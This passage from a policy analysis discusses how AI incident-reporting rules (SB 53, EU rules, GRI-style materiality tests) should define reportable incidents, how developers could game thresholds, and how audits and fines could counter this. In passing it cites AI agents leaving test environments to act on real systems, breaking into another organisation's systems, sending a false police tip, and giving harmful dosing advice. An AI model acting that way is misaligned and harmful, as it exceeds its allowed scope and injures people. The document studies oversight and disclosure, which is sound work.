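The federal definition covers agents that exceed their instructions but not a chatbot that injures people while doing what it was asked to do. The EU's definition does the reverse, at least when read narrowly. Neither is badly drafted for its purpose, but a developer could follow either one conscientiously and still not disclose a serious incident.

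The impact test works poorly for the visa applications, which did no apparent harm. The harm a model might do next time is hard to grade because it depends on which website the model finds. Asking what changes people's understanding of the risk, as Arnold and Llerena do, gives a much clearer answer, and the event belongs in a report to an authority even if its severity is low.

SB 53 is also less clear than a list of reportable incidents should be. It doesn't define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques", and the deception category requires someone to judge whether an event shows a "materially increased" risk. The law therefore has some of the vagueness of a materiality test without the breadth that would justify it. A developer could argue in good faith for weeks about what counts as deception. A rule about agents that leave their test environment would leave much less room for dispute.

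OpenAI's proposed amendment would be clearer but would still be a list with gaps. It covers conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise confidential information. The proposal followed the Hugging Face breach and fits it closely. It would not cover the visa applications, and probably not the false tip, because anyone may fill in a public form or send a tip to the police. If lawmakers add one category after each scandal, the list will keep missing new kinds of incident.

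### A list with a materiality clause

A rule could combine the two approaches by listing the events a developer must always report and also requiring it to report anything else of comparable importance. Form 8-K already combines automatic triggers with materiality tests.

For AI incidents, the list could consist of the floor for deaths and hospital admissions, the triggers for dangerous near misses (such as an agent's escape from its test environment), and any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. The developer would report these without debating whether they were material. The clause would cover any other event that caused, or could foreseeably have caused, harm as severe as the events on the list. For confidential reports, it could also cover events that reveal an important, previously unknown risk.

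Under such a rule, the Hugging Face breach and the dosing incident would both be on the list. The visa applications revealed a new way for a model to leave its practice environment, so they would fall under the clause, at least for a report to an authority. Whether the false tip qualifies would depend more on the details. If it named an innocent person, who might then have been arrested, the developer would have to treat the potential harm as serious.

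The wording "as severe as the events on the list" lets staff compare an unfamiliar event with examples, which is easier than deciding whether the event is "significant" in the abstract. It also keeps GRI's relative ranking out of the rule.

A developer could argue that an incident missing from the list can't be material, because lawmakers considered which incidents mattered and left it out. The rule should therefore state that an event's absence from the list is no evidence that it is unimportant. The materiality clause could also lead nervous lawyers to report everything. This risk matters most for public disclosure, where lawmakers could limit the clause to grave harm and to faults that users need to know about to protect themselves.

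The clause would be harder to enforce than the list. A regulator could reasonably punish a developer for hiding a listed event, but under the clause it might check only whether the developer considered the question honestly and recorded its reasons at the time. Lawmakers therefore shouldn't rely on the clause for any event they can already describe.

A regulator could add to the list as reports under the clause came in. After the visa applications, for example, it could add "an agent acts on a real system when its task was confined to a simulated one", and the next developer would not have to decide whether such an event was material. Someone would need the power to change the list. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and of its developers, but does not require it to review the definition of a critical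 safety incident.

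## Keeping the developer from setting the threshold to suit itself

Under a rule that combines a list of reportable events with a materiality clause, the developer must still decide whether an unlisted incident is material. GRI gives companies far more freedom. Once a company has ranked its impacts, GRI writes, "Where to set the threshold is up to the organization."

Several commenters on the 2020 draft objected. In the responses GRI published, the Italian energy company Eni predicted that reports would not be comparable if every company set its own threshold. The Forest Peoples Programme, a non-governmental organisation, opposed leaving the ranking to the company alone. GRI still lets each company set its own threshold, and the company's approach can vary with its business model, industry and location. That flexibility makes sense for a standard that covers both banks and mines, but AI developers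 have much more in common, so a shared threshold would be easier to write for them.

### How a developer could keep an incident unpublished

Suppose a developer has promised to publish any incident with a severity score of at least 4, and its chatbot's bad advice about medicines has just caused one that scores exactly 4. It could avoid publishing in at least five ways:

| Method | Example | Sign |
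|---|---|---|
| Moving the cut-off after the event | Managers raise the cut-off to 5 the following week | The criteria are newer than the incident |
| Splitting the harm | Staff open a separate entry for each medicine, so each entry has few victims | Many minor entries share a cause or a model version |
| Choosing friendly stakeholders | The developer asks only business customers and charities it funds how serious the harm was | It consulted nobody who was harmed, and nobody disagreed |
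| Overusing confidentiality | The developer withholds the whole incident to protect one technical detail | The omission has no specific reason or end date |
| Not investigating | Staff close the complaint because they could not reproduce the answer | Complaints of serious harm have no severity score |

None of these signs proves bad faith, since companies often update their materiality assessments. For *State of Play 2026* (2026), EFRAG used a language model, with manual checks, to analyse 905 sustainability statements for the 2025 financial year, and 82% of the companies described updating their assessment since the year before. The changes ranged from small corrections to new scores and thresholds, and some companies repeated the whole assessment after a merger. EFRAG doesn't say how many changed a threshold, or why. A developer may also have learned from an incident that its criteria were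 poor. It should be free to change them, but the old criteria should still apply to incidents that happened before the change, unless the new ones would require more disclosure.

Splitting is harder to spot because there is no single correct size for a topic. Beyond Business, an Israeli firm, warned GRI that a company could define a topic so narrowly that its report understated the topic's significance. A floor based on hospital admissions largely prevents this for grave injuries, since each admission counts no matter how staff classify it. Splitting is more effective at hiding losses spread thinly across many users. If a faulty shopping assistant cost its users $10 million in total, a developer that made a separate entry for each of 100 countries would record an average loss of $100,000 per entry.

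A developer with a good reason to withhold some details, such as a method of attack that still works, could publish the incident's date, type of harm and severity. It could also give a date for reviewing whether to publish the rest, such as the day it expects to have fixed the fault.

### What companies do with their discretion

Many companies don't publicly explain how they determine materiality. Van der Lugt, Andérez and MacFarland analysed the 2024 responses of 6,793 companies to an annual sustainability assessment by S&P Global, a financial data company, and found that 4,551 of them, or 67%, did. Their article gives the remainder as 23%, but it must be 33%, or 2,242 companies. In North America, where the leading AI developers are based, 47% of companies explained their process, the lowest share of any region.

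Of the 4,551 companies that described their process, 78% involved outside stakeholders. That is about 52% of the full sample, although some companies that did not describe their process may also involve them. The article also reports that 48% of companies use double materiality, but it gives this figure once as a share of all companies and once as a share of those that described their process. The true number could therefore be about 3,260 or about 2,180.

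European companies had to explain more about their thresholds. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, asked national authorities to examine the 2024 statements of 91 companies from 23 countries. About a third of the companies applied the European standards voluntarily. ESMA's *Materiality matters (!)* (2025) reports that close to 80% gave some explanation of their thresholds, while 17 companies gave none. The authorities chose the sample and did not try to make it representative.

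Many of the explanations revealed little. Companies typically scored each impact from 1 to 5 and treated anything above a certain score as material, and some merely copied the scoring steps from EFRAG's guidance. A cut-off of 3 means nothing to a reader unless the company also explains what earns a 3. ESMA praised companies that did so, for example by defining an environmental impact's scope as "low" if it occurred at one location and "medium" if it occurred at a few. In a few cases, companies lowered their scores to allow for their own preventive measures, which the standards in force at the time did not permit. An AI developer could similarly lower a dangerous fault's score because it had a filter meant to catch such faults.

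ESMA found that 93.8% of the 81 companies for which it had this information had consulted stakeholders. But EFRAG (2025), an earlier study of 656 statements, found that 97% of companies involved internal stakeholders while few involved wider society. So a company can truthfully report a consultation even if it mostly asked its own staff.

The choice of topics also affects statistics about incidents. In the 2025 study, EFRAG found that companies rarely reported human rights incidents. A year later, in a sample of 200 companies, it found that 93% of those that had called the relevant sub-topic material disclosed information about severe human rights incidents in their own workforce. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because the second excludes companies that had not called the sub-topic material. A developer that decided user safety was immaterial would likewise be left out of such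 a statistic, even if it had injured many users.

Academic research has a similar limitation. Most of the studies that Huq and Mohammadrezaei reviewed judge materiality from what companies published, so they can't detect an incident that a company left out. Allmendinger and colleagues started from public databases of incidents instead, so they could detect omissions, but only if the incidents had become public.

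### AI in corporate reports

Partnership on AI reviewed more than 200 formal reports and policies from 50 companies. It counted borderline cases as disclosure, so its figures probably overstate disclosure. The companies wrote most about dangers to themselves. In their reports, 84% mentioned the risk of breaking laws on technology and 80% mentioned the risk of cybersecurity breaches or system failures. Only 32% covered effects on workers, and 30% discussed the risks and opportunities of customers' use of AI. Partnership on AI also found almost no numbers on AI's effects on people and society, and large differences in disclosure between similar companies in the same industry.

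*Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Risk Dimension in Corporate Sustainability Reporting* (2026), a University of Maribor study, examined the 2024 reports of 20 large companies in telecommunications, finance, pharmaceuticals and retail, one per industry from each of five EU countries. The researchers answered the same yes-or-no questions about each report. Thirteen companies disclosed cybersecurity risks and nine covered data governance, but only two identified AI as a source of risk. Others mentioned AI only as an innovation. One researcher did the initial coding and the others reviewed it, but they did not calculate how often they agreed.

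The Maribor sample is small, is not meant to be representative, and consists mainly of companies that use AI rather than develop it. Reports on 2024 also predate the agent incidents of 2026. But both studies suggest that companies put AI under headings they already have. ESMA found the same habit. In its sample, 26.4% of companies reported a matter related to data, cybersecurity or AI, and companies filed what seemed to be similar matters under different topics. An AI developer could put an agent's break-in under "cybersecurity", where readers would expect to find attacks on the company, not by its model.

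### GRI's safeguards and their limits

GRI recommends that companies document the threshold and any change in their approach, including the reasons for the change. Douglas Hileman, an American consultant, had asked during the 2020 consultation that companies record these reasons, because new managers or financial pressure can lead a company to drop embarrassing topics. But the document is internal, so it is of little use to outsiders.

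GRI is stricter about publishing the result. A company that reports in accordance with the standards must describe its process and list its material topics, and it can't use confidentiality as a reason to omit either. It may omit information, with reasons, only from its explanation of how it manages each topic. This prevents a developer from keeping a material topic secret, but the developer could still withhold an incident within that topic.

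GRI also recommends that the board approve the list. During the consultation, the software firm Datamaran asked what questions directors should raise and which documents they should see, but GRI's final guidance on approval doesn't cover either. Directors who see only the finished list can't judge what managers left off it. They would need to see the incidents just below the cut-off, including any that managers had recently moved there. Even then, directors may share the managers' wish to avoid bad publicity.

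GRI also recommends but does not require outside assurance, in which an independent firm checks the report. All 91 companies in ESMA's sample had it, usually as limited assurance, in which the firm states only whether it found anything suggesting the report is wrong. Two companies received a qualified opinion, meaning the firm had reservations, and only one of these opinions concerned the materiality assessment. Yet the national authorities thought that only 61.7% of the companies had met the overall objective of explaining their assessment. The authorities were recording doubts, not proven breaches, so the assurance firms were not necessarily wrong, but a clean opinion is weak evidence that a company set its threshold fairly.

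Research on these safeguards is inconclusive. According to Huq and Mohammadrezaei, studies have found that independent boards, audit committees and outside assurance either are associated with better disclosure of material matters or make no significant difference. In an experiment by Green and Cheng, 77 auditors from the largest accounting firms did not consistently distinguish between relevant and irrelevant non-financial information when they set materiality thresholds. They had to judge relevance to the client's strategy, so auditors might do better with a clear definition of harm to people.

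### What an AI sector standard would add

GRI's sector standards limit discretion more effectively because someone other than the company lists the expected topics. The oil and gas standard, for example, includes land and resource rights. A company that omits this topic could explain that all its projects are in uninhabited areas and that it plans none elsewhere, which an outsider can check with a map.

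GRI has not written a standard for AI, but one could list harmful advice, agents that exceed their instructions, fraud with AI tools, theft of models, and damage to elections. A developer that left out fraud would then have to explain why, and a journalist could compare the explanation with reported scams. Eni suggested that companies in general start from their sector's list and add or remove topics only if their circumstances are unusual.

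GRI accepts a brief explanation, however, and a company may answer that other impacts were more significant. Stricter rules don't guarantee good explanations either. The European standards required companies to give some information about how they had assessed certain topics, even if they found them immaterial, and more than 27% of ESMA's sample gave none. A sector standard that only listed topics also wouldn't reveal whether a developer had left out an incident. An AI standard should therefore require developers to report how many incidents of each type met their published criteria, even if the number is zero, because a false zero is a much clearer breach than a vague paragraph about safety.

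### A record that an auditor could check

The developer could keep a short record of each decision, whether or not it published the incident. In the case of a patient whom a chatbot's advice put in hospital, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Version 3, filed with the regulator on 10 January | Whether the criteria are older than the incident |
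| Discovery | Complaint arrived on 2 March, and staff graded it on 3 March | Whether the dates match the original complaint |
| Scores | Scale 5, scope 1, irremediable character 4, based on a doctor's letter | Whether someone else would reach similar scores from the same evidence |
| Related events | Two earlier complaints about the same model | Whether staff split one fault into several |
| People consulted | The patient and an outside pharmacist | Whether anyone independent of the developer took part |
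| Dissent | An engineer thinks that more users received the same advice | Whether anyone answered the objection |
| Decision | Publish, but withhold the patient's age and town | Whether each omission has a reason |
| Reviewer | A safety manager with no sales targets | Whether the reviewer was free to disagree |

Filing the criteria with the regulator in advance keeps the developer from backdating them. Recording dissent helps identify the cases most worth checking, but staff may write less candidly if they expect a victim's lawyer to read their doubts in court. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting staff object anonymously, though it could not promise to keep the record out of court.

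The auditor should choose cases from the original complaints and system logs rather than the developer's list of incidents, because the list leaves out anything staff never graded. If staff had wrongly dismissed 5% of complaints, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the developer had hidden a single complaint among 10,000, the same sample would have only a 0.6% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore also look at every complaint that mentions death, hospital or the police.

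### Making it costly not to look

A record doesn't help if the developer avoids learning about incidents. The usual objection to strict disclosure duties is that they encourage this, because a developer can't disclose what it doesn't know. The objection is serious. Suppose publishing an incident costs a developer $5 million in lost business, the fine for hiding one is $50 million, and the authorities discover 20% of hidden incidents. Hiding a known incident then has an expected cost of $10 million, so publishing is cheaper. But if the fine applies only to incidents the developer knew about, ignoring a complaint that might reveal one costs nothing.

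Lawmakers could extend the fine to developers that ignore a credible complaint that turns out to be about a real incident. Suppose an investigation costs $100,000 and one complaint in ten is about a real incident. Investigating and publishing then costs $600,000 per complaint on average, while ignoring the complaint has an expected cost of $1 million. If the fine were only $25 million, ignoring complaints would be cheaper again. Since a large developer may lose more business from bad publicity than a small one, a fine based on revenue would work better than a fixed amount.

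A safe harbour, which GovAI wants governments to try out, would give the developer less reason to avoid disclosure. A regulator could waive its own fine for the underlying fault if the developer reported it promptly and fully. The waiver should not cover a developer that changed its criteria after the event. It should also leave victims free to sue, since otherwise they would lose compensation in order to encourage the developer to report. The waiver would work best for confidential reports, because these don't drive customers away.

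Whistleblowers can reveal what an auditor or a victim would miss, such as an instruction to stop grading complaints until after a product launch. The decision record would make their claims easier to prove, because an employee could point to a missing entry or a late change in the criteria. Whistleblowers need protection from dismissal and a way to reach the regulator without going through their managers. Even with both, they can't report a fault that nobody at the company has examined.

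Developers also have their own reasons to look for faults. They need to fix their products, and victims may find the evidence first, as Hugging Face did. These reasons are weakest for thinly spread harms, such as slanted answers about an election, where only the developer's logs would show the pattern. For such harms, the law would have to require minimum monitoring, such as regular review of a random sample of conversations, with protection for users' privacy.

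A developer that reviews more of its conversations could look less safe because it finds more incidents. Suppose one developer reviews 10% of its conversations and finds 50 incidents, while another of the same size reviews 1% and finds 10. If both samples are random, the first developer has about 500 incidents in total and the second about 1,000, but a reader who saw only the published counts would trust the second more. Developers should therefore publish how much they reviewed alongside the number of incidents they found.
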